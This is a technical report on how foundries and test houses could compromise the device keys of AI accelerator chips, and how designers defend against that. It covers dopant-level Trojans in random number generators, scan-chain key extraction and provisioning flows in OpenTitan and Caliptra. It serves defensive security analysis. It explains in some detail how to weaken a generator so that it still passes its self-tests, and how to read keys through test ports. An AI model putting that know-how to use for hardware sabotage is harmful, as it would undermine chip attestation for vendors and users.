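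Every chip of a locked design needs the same correct key, and a foundry that can't work it out from the layout might still learn it from a leak or from the machine that loads it. The foundry could then load the key into each extra die, or make new masks with the correct bits wired in permanently. To prevent overproduction, the original scheme adds a second key that is different for each chip. That should stop a foundry that uses the vendor's masks unchanged. But a foundry that knew the common key and was willing to make new masks could presumably wire that key in and leave out the check of the individual one.

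### Altered masks

A foundry willing to change masks can also try to steal device keys directly. It could add a small circuit that copies x to a place where software can read it, or that hides a few bits of x at a time in data the chip sends out. Generating x on the chip, using a PUF or scrambling the seed would not prevent this, because the chip needs x in usable form whenever it signs. The foundry could also weaken the random number generator so that it can predict x.

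If a foundry adds a circuit that leaks x, someone must still collect the leaked keys later, from the server that contains the chip or from its network traffic, because the foundry normally has the die only before x exists. Whoever collects the keys can then clone the chip in software.

The added circuit has to fit into a crowded layout without slowing the chip or making it fail the vendor's tests, so the foundry needs engineers who understand the design well. The circuit will also be in every chip made with the altered masks, and the vendor can look for it by taking a few finished chips apart and comparing them with the original layout. The foundry could lower the risk of being caught by using the altered masks for only some of the wafers, but it would then have to pay for a second set of masks, keep the wafers separate, and involve more people.

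By contrast, reading the layout doesn't change the chips, and one engineer with the right access might manage it alone. Overproduction falls in between, since the chips look normal but the extra wafers use machine time and materials that other employees may be tracking.

The foundry company itself has little financial reason to cheat. El Massad and colleagues put the cost of a foundry for the most advanced chips at over $5 billion in 2017. At $30,000 per finished accelerator, the 3,000 extra K1s would sell for $90 million, which is less than 2 per cent of that cost even before subtracting memory and packaging. A foundry caught doing this could lose the customers that keep its plants full. An employee with a buyer for the layout has much less to lose, and a government that wants access to other countries' data centres may not care about the money.

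## Could a foundry weaken the random numbers behind device keys?

A foundry could make the device keys of a whole chip model guessable by altering a few hundred transistor groups in the random number generator. Researchers have designed such a change for a generator modelled on Intel's, and the weakened version still passed its self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry doing this to a real product. The threat applies to any chip that generates its own key, which may include Nvidia's GPUs.

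### How a chip turns noise into a key

Suppose the K1 has a generator like the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. The generator's noise source is a pair of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop so that each drives the other. The loop can settle in either of two states. The circuit repeatedly balances the loop between them, and electrical noise tips it into one of them, producing one raw bit each time.

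Raw bits tend to be slightly uneven, so the chip doesn't use them directly. A health test checks that they vary enough. A conditioner then uses the encryption method AES to condense many raw bits into a 256-bit seed. The last stage, which Intel calls the rate matcher, expands each seed into up to 512 random numbers of 128 bits each.

The rate matcher stores two 128-bit numbers, K and c. To produce an output, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES, using K as the key. It then uses further AES results to change both K and c. These steps are deterministic, so anyone who knows K and c can calculate the next output. The design is secure because an attacker would have to guess all 256 bits of K and c. But AES output looks random even if most of those bits never change, which makes this stage a good place to hide sabotage.

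### A change that leaves the wiring alone

Dopants are impurities that a foundry implants in silicon to control how it conducts electricity. There are two types, and masks determine which type goes where. Becker and colleagues showed that using the wrong type in parts of a transistor can connect its output permanently to the power supply, or cut the output off from ground. The shapes of the transistors and all the metal wiring stay the same.

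They applied this to the flip-flops that store K and c, one bit each. Changing the dopants in 4 of a flip-flop's 32 transistors makes it always output 1 or always output 0. They fixed all 128 bits of K and all but 32 bits of c. The generator can then produce only 2³² different outputs, about 4.3 billion, and whoever chose the fixed bits can list them all.

An attacker can get the weakened generator past the chip's self-test. Whenever the chip powers up, it replaces the noise source with a fixed sequence, runs that sequence through the later stages, and reduces four of the outputs to a 32-bit checksum. If the checksum matches a stored value, the chip passes this part of the test. An attacker who knows the sequence can simulate different choices of fixed bits until one produces the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so its results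 wouldn't look suspicious. The weakened generator also passed every test in a suite from NIST, the US standards agency.

Intel relied on the self-test instead of the usual test connections because those connections could undermine the generator's security. A change that passes the self-test would therefore also pass the factory's functional tests of the generator.

Becker and colleagues worked with an open library of circuit layouts and a design derived from Intel's, not with an Intel chip. In a conference talk in August 2013, they said the limiting factor in practice was probably reverse-engineering the design and learning the test procedure. That is less of an obstacle for a foundry than for most attackers. Vashistha and colleagues include the test vectors, the inputs used to test a chip, among the design details a foundry can see.

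Dopant changes can also leak a key without weakening it. In their second design, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that the gates used more power for certain data. The circuit still computed the right answers, and the change made it no more vulnerable to the common power-measurement attacks they tried. But in simulation, someone who knew about the change could easily recover the key by measuring the circuit's power use. This would suit an attacker who later had the chip, such as a smuggler.

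### How many chips would share a key

Suppose that a foundry has weakened the K1's generator in this way, and that each chip computes its device key x by hashing one output. There are then 2³² possible keys. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2³² chance of sharing a key, so the expected number of matching pairs is

1,000,000 × 999,999 / (2 × 2³²) ≈ 116.

Two chips with the same x also have the same public key X, which appears in their certificates. A cloud company that compared the public keys of its 100,000 K1s should expect to find about one matching pair. The vendor is better placed to catch repeats because it signs every certificate, and its signing software could reject any repeated public key. The first repeat would typically turn up after about 82,000 chips.

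A careful attacker would leave more bits unknown. With 40 unknown bits, the expected number of matching pairs among a million chips falls to 0.45, and with 48 it falls to 0.002. Guessing 48 bits takes 65,536 times as much work as guessing 32, but the attacker has to do it only once for the whole model, because they can compare each guess with every K1 certificate at once.

The count also depends on how the chip builds its key. If the K1 joined two 128-bit outputs to make a 256-bit x and took a new seed between them, x would have 64 unknown bits and repeats would be very unlikely. The key would still be weak, because the attacker could make a table of the 2³² possible contributions of the first half to X, then subtract each possible contribution of the second half from X and look up the result in the table. That takes about 2³³ calculations instead of 2⁶⁴. Hashing the two outputs together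 would block this shortcut.

By the same arithmetic, a tester can expose the 32-bit version with a single chip. A million outputs take up only 16 megabytes, and about 116 pairs of them should be identical, whereas a sound generator would practically never repeat a 128-bit number. But the tester needs access to the generator's output, which a root of trust may not allow.

A more ambitious foundry could give every chip a different key by making the chip compute x from its serial number and a secret that only the attacker knows. The attacker could then read the serial number in a chip's certificate and calculate x in one step. Statistical tests on the keys would find nothing wrong. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) points out that a backdoored generator can be impossible to detect from its output alone.

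But this version would be harder to hide in the silicon. The foundry would have to route the serial number to the generator, and new wires are much easier to see than new dopants. A K1 that generated its key twice would also get the same key both times, unless the added circuit included something that changed between attempts. The vendor could check for repeated keys on a few sample chips before making their keys permanent.

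### Signatures need random numbers too

A weak random number generator can expose a device key even if the key was generated elsewhere. Since a Schnorr signature contains s = k + ex, anyone who learns the random number k can work out the device key, x = (s − k)/e. If k has only 2³² possible values, an attacker with one signed report can compute kG for each value until one matches the R in the signature.

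Injecting a perfectly random x from outside therefore wouldn't protect a K1 with a sabotaged generator. Designers can avoid the problem by having the chip calculate k from x and the message instead of drawing it at random. Nvidia's public documents don't make clear which method its GPUs use.

### Weak generators in certified smart cards

Certification can miss a generator far worse than the one Becker and colleagues designed. Taiwan's government issues smart cards that citizens use to sign documents online. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) examined more than two million public keys from these cards and worked out the secret keys for 184 of them.

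The cards used RSA, in which a public key is the product of two large secret primes. Factoring one such product is very hard, but a computer can quickly find a prime that two products share. The researchers broke 103 of the keys this way. The shared primes also revealed patterns in how the generator failed, and the researchers used these patterns to break the other 81.

The generator in the card's Renesas chip often got stuck in a short cycle, such as 001001001. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* reports that 46 of the keys contained the same prime. Simple automated checks would catch such a cycle, but the certifiers had apparently tested only a few chips in a limited range of conditions, and there is no evidence that they assessed the generator's design.

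The chip had a German security certificate and the card had one from the US and Canadian governments. The North American certificate was valid only when the card ran in a mode that checked the random number generator for obvious failures, but the card could also run without those checks. About 10,000 cards went out in the unchecked mode because of what the Taiwanese authority called human error. The authority first revoked only the certificates that shared primes. It later had to contact 408 registration offices to trace the rest of the vulnerable batch.

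Nobody has suggested that the Taiwanese failure was deliberate, but it shows that a certificate is weak evidence that a generator is sound unless the certifiers examined its design and raw output. The checked mode hashed the raw bits before use, which would have hidden the patterns that revealed the fault without adding any randomness. A similar fault in an AI accelerator would be harder to diagnose if the chip conditioned its raw bits as Intel's generator does.

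### What a microscope can find

Comparing a dismantled chip with its layout requires an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four chips from progressively finer manufacturing processes. One team changed ten cells (small standard circuits such as a NAND gate) in each design file, so it no longer matched the chip. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and looked for the differences.

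| Process | Cells in the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Inspection found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, but the three it missed were all in chips made with the finest process. At that size, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

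Better pictures would only partly help. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell. This method found all the replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, but it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. Some cells with different functions had identical via patterns, so this method cannot tell them apart. There was one such pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries and five in the 28-nanometre library. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input through unchanged.

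Dorschel and colleagues then used these lookalikes to design an attack in which swapping two cells in a small 28-nanometre processor made it treat every program as fully privileged. They verified this in simulation, without manufacturing the chip. A foundry that wanted to weaken a random number generator would still have to find swaps that made keys predictable and passed the self-test. Banning the nine lookalike cell types from the 28-nanometre design would let an inspector recognise any of them as tampering, and it increased the design's area by only 0.013 per cent.

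Neither study looked for changed dopants, which ordinary images of this kind don't reliably show. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 method from Sugawara and colleagues for making dopants visible in an electron microscope, but they expect it to be extremely costly to apply to an entire die. So an inspector could in principle see Becker and colleagues' change, but would have to look for it specifically.

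Puschner and colleagues photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At the same pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres. An inspector could save most of that time by photographing only the root of trust and its random number generator, but might miss a circuit elsewhere that leaks the key.

Current accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as processes shrink. This is a reasonable extrapolation rather than a measured trend, because they had only one 28-nanometre library. Work at 7 nanometres has dealt more with prevention than with imaging. In one exercise, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts against three attackers, and even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable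 weaknesses.

Infrared light can pass through silicon and image a chip without destroying it, but at much lower resolution. Flashbots thinks dopant changes that make a PUF less random may be the hardest kind of sabotage to find this way.

### Has a foundry ever done this?

Becker and colleagues said in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a chip) and that all the examples came from academia. The later demonstrations by Puschner, Dorschel and their colleagues also used changes the researchers had made themselves.

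*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) mentions suspicions that certain processors have deliberate backdoors in their random number generators. The best-documented backdoor in a generator came from a standard rather than a foundry. Whoever chose a constant in Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm proposed as a NIST standard, could predict the rest of its output from a small sample. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2016) connects this weakness to an attack on Juniper network equipment.

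No cases have been confirmed, but that is only modestly reassuring because few people have the equipment or design files to look for a dopant change. Such sabotage may still be rare, since an attacker would gain more from stealing a signing key, with less engineering work.

### Testing the generator from outside

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a reply to Becker and colleagues' paper, Metzger (2013) called on chip companies to provide access to the raw output of their hardware random number generators. Such access would probably have quickly exposed the problem with the Taiwanese cards. It wouldn't expose the sabotage that Becker and colleagues designed, because the noise source works normally and the damage is at a later stage of the generator.

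A tester could catch that change by feeding the later stages an unpredictable sequence and comparing the full output with a software model. The foundry can prepare for one known 32-bit checksum, but not for inputs that the tester chooses afterwards. The comparison should also happen outside the chip, since a foundry could alter an answer stored on it. However, the K1 would need a connection that lets outsiders control its generator, and the vendor would have to close it before the chip creates its real key.

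### Adding randomness from elsewhere

Another approach is to give the chip some randomness from outside, in case its own generator is bad. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (2013) proposes an "entropy authority", a server that contributes to a device's key and certifies that the result is random enough.

In a simplified version, the K1 sends the server a hash of X, which commits it to that value. The server replies with a random number a, and the chip reveals X and uses x + a as its device key. The server can check that the new public key equals X + aG without being told x. A foundry that can predict x also needs a to work out the device key. It might get a from an accomplice at the test house where the exchange takes place. Encrypting the message wouldn't help much if the chip's encryption secrets were predictable. Using several servers protects against one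 dishonest server, but not against someone who records everything that enters the chip.

Small chips can handle this sort of protection. *True2F* (Dauterman, 2018) describes login tokens that resist both faults and backdoors. With this protection, a login takes the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23. However, the K1 would also need to protect the k in each signature, because a predictable k would reveal x + a just as it reveals x.

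A PUF is another possible source. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) explains that researchers call PUFs "manufacturer resistant" because a manufacturer can't predict or control the variations they depend on. Bellemare also says that the security limits of PUFs need more study. The claim is strongest if the foundry builds the PUF as designed. A foundry might be able to make some of the PUF's cells predictable by changing dopants.

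Hashing the PUF's secret together with the generator's output should give a strong key if either source is sound. The foundry would then have to weaken both, or sabotage the circuit that combines them. Combining the sources is worthwhile, but the key's security still depends on hardware the same foundry made.

### Splitting the key between foundries

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017) split the key among chips from different manufacturers to avoid relying on one foundry. Each chip i picks its own secret xᵢ and publishes a hash of its public value xᵢG before publishing the value itself. Publishing the hash first prevents a dishonest chip from choosing its value after seeing the others. The complete secret is the sum of all the xᵢ, but no chip ever holds it. The chips sign by combining partial signatures, and an attacker needs every chip's secret.

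Researchers built a board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, each group containing chips from different manufacturers. If each chip had an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three chips in a group were compromised would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The chance would be higher if the manufacturers shared a supplier or answered to the same government.

This suits the hardware security module that holds a vendor's signing key, since the vendor can buy chips for it from several manufacturers, but it is less suitable for the K1's identity. The K1 could hold one part of the key and a separate security chip on its board the other, so that a valid report required both. A foundry that had sabotaged only the K1 then couldn't clone the identity entirely in software. But it could still imitate the K1's part in software and use the real security chip for the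 other, as long as someone kept that chip powered and connected.

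## Can keys be read out through test and debug ports?

A test house can read out a device key without sabotaging anything if the chip holds the key while its test functions are open. Vendors can avoid this by closing the test functions before the key exists. That isn't always enough, because vendors reopen chips that fail, leave engineering samples partly open, and can miss a step.

### Why a tester has to see inside

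The K1 has billions of transistors, and finding a broken one through the ordinary pins alone would be hard, so designers add scan chains. A chip keeps the bits it is working on in flip-flops. In normal mode, each flip-flop takes its next bit from the logic around it. In test mode, a switch beside each flip-flop connects it to the previous flip-flop instead, forming a chain. On each clock tick, every bit moves one place along the chain, a bit from the tester enters at one end, and a bit leaves at the other.

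The tester shifts in a pattern, switches the chip to normal mode for one clock tick so that the logic acts on the pattern, and shifts out the result. If the result differs from what the design software predicted, the die is faulty. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2022) describes the usual connection to the outside, a five-pin interface called JTAG. Its pins carry a clock, a mode signal, a reset signal, data in and data out. Engineers also use JTAG for debugging, which can include taking control of the chip's processor.

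Suppose the K1 kept a four-bit key, 1011, in four flip-flops on a scan chain. Anyone who switched the chip to test mode could read out the whole key in four clock ticks.

A tester can still work out the key if those four flip-flops are left off the chain. Suppose the chip mixes the key with an input by flipping each input bit where the key has a 1. The input 0110 becomes 1101, which the chip stores in other flip-flops that are on the chain. A tester who knows the input and shifts out 1101 can see that the first, third and fourth bits flipped, so the key is 1011. Real ciphers mix the key in more thoroughly, but their early steps leak it in a similar way.

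### The first scan attacks

Yang, Wu and Karri published the first scan attack on a cipher in 2004. They attacked DES, an older encryption standard, on a chip that kept its key in secure memory. They fed the chip chosen inputs to work out which position in the scan chain held which bit, then recovered the key from three known inputs. In simulation, the attack took about 42,000 clock cycles, or roughly 4 milliseconds with a 10 MHz clock. A similar attack worked on AES, the current standard.

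*Scan design called portal for hackers* (Goering, 2004) collected the industry's reactions. An engineer at NEC said that the weakness was already well known but the detailed analysis was new. Karri didn't know of any real attack through a scan chain, though some makers of high-end smart cards had begun to avoid them. Erik Jan Marinessen of Philips replied that an outsider can't easily find the scan pins on a modern security chip. This doesn't apply to a test house, which gets the pin locations and test patterns from the vendor. Marinessen also said that a chip should shut off its test features before it uses secrets, which is the basis of current designs.

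Device signing keys are vulnerable too. The survey *Test versus Security* covers scan attacks on public-key systems as well as on ciphers like DES. A chip that computes xG typically works through x a few bits at a time, so an intermediate result can reveal the bits used so far.

### Attempts to protect an open scan chain

One simple defence erases the flip-flops whenever the chip switches from normal mode to test mode. *New Scan-Based Attack Using Only the Test Mode* describes an attack that runs entirely in test mode, so the erasure never happens.

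Another defence scrambles the data on the chain. The designers insert gates that flip bits at places determined by a secret key, and the vendor gives the test house patterns that already allow for the flips. The test house can then tell good chips from bad without knowing what the flip-flops contain. *ScanSAT* (Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues, 2019) broke this defence by treating the scrambled chain as a logic-locked circuit. The software finds an input for which two candidate keys would give different outputs, tries it on a working chip, and discards every key that would give the wrong output. It recovered the scrambling key every time, even in designs that change the key periodically. The attacker needs a working chip and the netlist. A test house has plenty of chips but would have to get the netlist from the foundry or reconstruct it.

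Designers can also let testers load the scan chain but not read it. *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (2019) found that key bits can still affect the chip's ordinary outputs, which an attacker can observe. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) concludes that existing countermeasures either give limited protection or are rather costly.

Secrets are safer if vendors keep them out of the chip until nobody needs the scan chain. Vendors can then lock the chain with fuses, passwords or both. Pearce and colleagues caution that someone with physical access and enough time may still defeat these locks. But a test house that handles thousands of chips a day would find that much harder than reading an open port.

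### A catalogued weakness

In 2020, three Intel employees submitted this problem to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of design flaws run by the research organisation MITRE. The entry, *CWE-1297*, covers chips that don't adequately protect confidential data from test houses. It says that many test and debug modes are still accessible when a chip reaches the test house. Chip companies rely heavily on non-disclosure agreements, but a test house has many customers, its computers may be insecure, and any employee could be dishonest.

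In MITRE's example, the memory of an unfinished chip holds a key that unlocks every chip of that generation. If the test house leaks the key, even by accident, the whole generation is exposed. MITRE recommends erasing secrets before handing chips over and making each unlock request open only one chip, and it rates these measures as moderately effective. A related MITRE entry, *CWE-1273*, covers unlock passwords that the designer, foundry and test house all share. In its hypothetical case, a foundry sends one customer's passwords to the team serving another customer.

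Neither entry shows how often this happens, because the catalogue describes types of flaw rather than incidents.

### Lifecycle states and tokens

OpenTitan and Caliptra both store the lifecycle state in fuses, so a chip can't go back to an earlier state. Most of the important state changes require a token, which works like a password. The table combines OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* with CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

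| State | Purpose | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip from the foundry | Closed until someone supplies a token | The same |
| Test unlocked | Electrical tests | Scan and debug open; hardware bars root secrets | Scan and debug open; the tester writes the tokens |
| Test locked | Protection between tests | Scan and debug closed | The same |
| Manufacturing | Writing the device secret | No separate state | Scan closed; limited JTAG access |
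| Production | Normal use | Scan and debug closed; the chip gets its root secrets here | Scan closed; opening debug requires a signature |
| Return | Diagnosing failed chips | Scan and debug open again | The same |
| Scrap | End of life | Chip disabled | Chip disabled and its fuse secrets erased |

OpenTitan's tokens are 128 bits long. According to its *Theory of Operation*, the chip hashes the token it receives and compares the result with a stored hash. It adds 1 to a counter in its fuses before each check, and permanently stops changing state after 24 changes or attempts, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing a token.

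The token that unlocks a raw chip is the same for all chips of a design. A foundry can usually recover any secret in a design by reading the masks, but in this case it would find only the token's hash. Whoever performs wafer sort needs the token itself, but a leaked token would unlock only raw chips, which are still blank.

### Before or after the port closes

One way to give an AI chip its secret key is for a tester to write it into the fuses at wafer sort, when the scan chain is open. After packaging, the chip goes to final test, where the test house needs the scan chain again because packaging can damage a die. Both test sites can read the key unless the designers have shielded it. Locking the chip between sites protects the key only in transit.

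In the second, the test house finishes all scan tests, permanently closes the scan chain, and only then has the K1 generate x. No tester ever handles a chip that has both an open scan chain and a key. The vendor loses some convenience, because it can no longer use scan to diagnose a chip that fails during provisioning.

OpenTitan and Caliptra both follow the second order. In the test states, OpenTitan's hardware stops software from writing root secrets, but OpenTitan acknowledges that a malicious tester could get around this by misusing the scan chain. The chip has no root secret to read at that point, so the greater danger may be that the tester writes one they already know. The provisioning software could detect this by checking that the fuses are blank before it starts, since a blown fuse can't be reset.

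A PUF makes the order harder to enforce, because its secret exists as soon as the foundry makes the die, and a test house might be able to read it during wafer sort. The designers would have to block access to the PUF's output until the chip leaves the test states.

It is also unclear how much debug access Caliptra's manufacturing state allows. The guide's text describes debug access as open again in this state, but its table of permissions shows no scan access and only limited JTAG access. Some of that access depends on choices by the company that builds Caliptra into its chip.

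### Tokens that the tester has seen

A tester that writes a token into a chip can keep a copy. OpenTitan delivers the unlock tokens to each die unencrypted. This does little harm for the tokens that control the test states, because they stop working once the chip enters production.

The return token is more dangerous because it opens a chip that already has an identity. In OpenTitan, this token is different for every chip and shares a protected block of fuses with the root key, so nobody can write it in the normal way until the chip has left the test states. In Caliptra's guide, the tester writes the return token earlier, in the test-unlocked state. A tester that gets the token itself could record every chip's token and use it years later on any of those chips it obtained. If the design compares hashes, as OpenTitan does, the vendor can prevent this by giving the tester only the hash.

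To debug a Caliptra chip in production, the vendor can use a signature instead of a token. The chip needs only a public key to check the signature, so a test house learns nothing useful from writing that key to the chip. Caliptra allows up to eight levels of debug access with different privileges. OpenTitan's designers considered temporary debug access in production too dangerous and left it out.

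### Returned chips

When expensive chips fail, the vendor's engineers, or a test house working for them, need the scan chain to find out why. In OpenTitan, a chip that enters the return state for this testing can never go back into service. OpenTitan erases the owner's data from flash memory before the chip enters that state. It also uses the lifecycle state in calculating the chip's keys, so a returned chip computes different keys from the ones it used in production.

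This may not fully protect the old identity. OpenTitan's tables show that the hardware still receives the root key in the return state, when scan is open again. Someone who captured the root key and the other inputs to the calculation might be able to work out the production keys in software. It is unclear from the tables whether the chip's other defences would prevent that.

The vendor can easily remedy this by revoking a chip's certificate before anyone opens the chip. The chip won't return to service, so revocation doesn't take a working accelerator out of use. An owner who doesn't trust the repair process can ask for OpenTitan chips in a variant of the production state that permanently rules out the return state, but then the vendor can't fully diagnose failures.

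### Engineering samples

Software developers need chips before production begins, with debug access to find their mistakes. OpenTitan has a development state for this, in which the processor's debug port is open and the scan chain is closed. A chip in this state can receive an identity.

If a vendor certified such samples the same way as finished chips, someone who controlled a sample's processor might make it sign false reports with its genuine key, without extracting the key from the chip. OpenTitan reduces the risk by deriving different keys in different states and by requiring signed software on every chip it ships. A vendor could also certify samples under a separate signing key, which verifiers would reject.

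### Fuses that nobody blew

A chip whose test port was left open by mistake works normally and may have a valid certificate. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), an Intel white paper, lists wrong fuse settings as a provisioning threat because they can keep sensitive functions available after the chip leaves the factory. A dishonest employee could leave the port open deliberately and call it an oversight if anyone noticed. Honest mistakes of this sort happen with other products. For example, 10,000 Taiwanese smart cards went out in the unchecked mode.

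The harm from forgetting to blow a fuse depends on how the chip behaves while the fuse is blank. If the port is open until someone blows the fuse, it stays open. OpenTitan treats blank fuses as the raw state, in which almost nothing works. A chip left in a test state can't use its key system or produce the message it needs to obtain a certificate.

Caliptra's sequence leaves a small gap because the chip sends its certificate request in the manufacturing state and moves to the production state afterwards. If a tester skipped the last step, a certified chip could ship while still open to debugging by someone with the right token. The vendor can catch this by checking the lifecycle state of finished chips at another site, or by including the state in attestation reports so that verifiers can reject any chip that isn't in the production state.

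### What this means for AI accelerators

Of the two designs, Caliptra is closer to an accelerator, but its provisioning guide doesn't name any accelerator that follows its sequence. A company can also use the Caliptra trademark without following the guide. So a buyer who learns that an accelerator contains Caliptra still doesn't know whether its secret was written before or after the scan chain closed.

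Nvidia's patents describe the H100's key as burned into fuses "during silicon manufacturing", which fits either order. Buyers could ask Nvidia what lifecycle state the GPU is in when it gets its key, who holds the tokens that reopen it, and whether Nvidia revokes a failed GPU's certificate before sending the GPU for analysis.

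## What do test programs, fuse writers and enrollment records expose?

A test house that can't read a device key through the scan chain may still see the key on its way into the chip, or find it later in a factory database. A chip that generates its own key and sends out only the public half avoids both problems. But the test house still runs the programs that set the chip's fuses and carry its certificate request, so it may be able to change the fuse settings or the request even if it can't read the private key.

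### The machines on the test floor

Automatic test equipment (ATE) runs a test program that checks the chip and blows its fuses. The test house needs a lot of information from the vendor to do this. According to the University of Florida lecture on overproduction, the designer gives the foundry and the assembly firm all the test patterns.

An Intel patent by Gotze, Iovino and Li (2017), *Secure provisioning of secret keys during integrated circuit manufacturing*, describes how keys reach a chip's fuses. An advanced desktop or laptop processor may have thousands to tens of thousands of fuses that hold keys. A central system generates the keys and sends them over encrypted links to the testers. There may be several testers or several tens, often run by different operators and sometimes in different cities or countries. The links protect the keys in transit, but the tester often has access to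 the individual bits because it has to burn them into the fuses. Gotze and colleagues warn that an operator could secretly install a corrupted test program to collect the keys.

Encrypting each chip's fuse key with a key built into the design would let the tester pass the fuse key on without being able to read it. But a dishonest test house could store the encrypted fuse keys for years and decrypt them all once somebody extracted the built-in key. Nvidia's shared factory keys have the same weakness.

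Gotze and colleagues therefore add a PUF. The chip derives a key from its PUF, encrypts that key with the built-in key and sends the result out through one tester. Later, the central system encrypts the fuse key with the PUF key and sends it in through a second tester, possibly at another site. To get the fuse key, a thief who knows the built-in key now also needs recordings of the traffic through both testers. In the version covered by the patent's claims, the chip sends out a public key derived from the PUF, so even both recordings wouldn't be enough. The thief would have to replace that public key with their own as it passed through the first tester. The patent shows that Intel's engineers took the risk of key theft on test floors seriously when they filed it in 2012, but it doesn't show which method Intel uses.

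### Two ways to give a chip its secrets

OpenTitan's provisioning specification adds another machine to the test floor: the provisioning appliance, a local server with an HSM attached. On the test floor, the designers trust only this appliance and the chip itself with secrets. The testers reach the appliance over a local network, and it connects to the vendor's cloud services over an encrypted link.

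The specification offers two flows, which start the same way. The tester writes a serial number and unlock tokens at wafer sort. At final test, once the scan chain is closed, it loads the provisioning software. The chip checks the vendor's signature on this software before running it.

In the injection flow, the appliance creates the secrets:

1. The chip generates a temporary key pair. It sends out the public half and its serial number, with a tag computed from a secret that it shares with the appliance.
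2. The tester passes the message to the appliance, which recomputes the tag and stops if the two don't match.
3. The appliance generates the chip's permanent secrets and signs a certificate. It encrypts all of this so that only the chip's temporary private key can open it.
4. The tester sends the encrypted package to the chip. The chip checks that the package came from an approved appliance, decrypts it, and writes the secrets into its fuses and flash memory.
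5. The tester loads the factory software. The chip restarts, derives its device key, compares the public half with the certificate, and reports the result to the tester.

In the self-generation flow, the chip creates the secrets with its own random number generator, stores them and locks the fuses. It then sends out its public key and serial number with a tag. The appliance checks the tag and signs a certificate. The chip checks a tag on the certificate before storing it. The last step is the same as in injection.

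Without the tag on the chip's message, a dishonest tester could put its own temporary public key into the injection message, and the appliance would encrypt the permanent secrets for the tester instead of the chip. In self-generation, the same substitution would get the tester a certificate for its own key.

| Party | What it learns in injection | What it learns in self-generation |
|---|---|---|
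| Chip | Its own secrets | Its own secrets |
| Tester | Serial number, tokens, encrypted secrets | Serial number, tokens, public key, certificate |
| Appliance | The chip's secrets | Public key |
| Vendor's online registry | Certificate | Certificate |

Someone who controls the appliance can therefore clone every chip it provisions by injection. If the chips generate their own keys, that person can't clone them but can still forge identities by signing false certificates.

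The best argument for injection is that one well-tested generator in an HSM may be more reliable than the generators in a million chips, any of which could be defective. But a vendor can get much of this benefit by having the appliance act as an entropy authority, which adds randomness to a key that the chip generates.

OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* (2025) describes a newer process that resembles self-generation. The code for its final-test step, OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, creates the secrets on the chip and builds three certificates. Only the first needs an outside signature. The chip signs each of the other two with the key that the previous certificate covers.

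In OpenTitan's newer process, the chip receives only a hash of the return token, which reopens a failed chip for diagnosis. The appliance encrypts the token with a public key whose matching private key is in an offline HSM, and keeps no copy of the token, so a thief would find little on the test floor.

### What 10,000 stolen records are worth

The factory usually keeps an enrollment record for each chip so that the vendor can recognise the chip later. Suppose a thief copies the records of 10,000 K1s.

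If the records contain device keys of 256 bits each, the thief needs only 320 kilobytes of storage to clone all 10,000 chips. If the vendor finds out, it can revoke the certificates, but each K1 then needs a new certificate and a new key, and the hardware may not allow a new key.

Symmetric secrets are as valuable to a thief as private keys, and harder for the vendor to delete. The factory can delete its copy of a private key after injecting it into the chip, because verifiers need only the public key. The chip and the verifier share a symmetric secret, so somebody has to keep a database of these secrets for as long as the chips are in service. Intruders targeted such records at RSA, which makes login tokens, and Gemalto, which made SIM cards.

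The Intel patent has a similar weakness. It hides the keys from the testers, but the central database holds each chip's fuse key, its built-in key and, in the simplest version, its PUF key. Gotze and colleagues assume that this database is at a well-protected site, but an employee there could steal far more than the operator of a single tester could.

The value of stolen PUF responses depends on how the system uses them. In some systems, the factory sends each chip a list of inputs, called challenges, and records the responses. A verifier later picks an unused challenge from the list and checks whether the chip gives the recorded response. With 1,000 challenge-response pairs per chip, and 32 bytes for each challenge and each response, the records for 10,000 chips take up 640 megabytes. A thief with these records can impersonate any of the chips, because the verifier can only use challenges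 on the list. The vendor could record new pairs, but for some types of PUF the thief could build a model from the stolen pairs that predicts the new responses.

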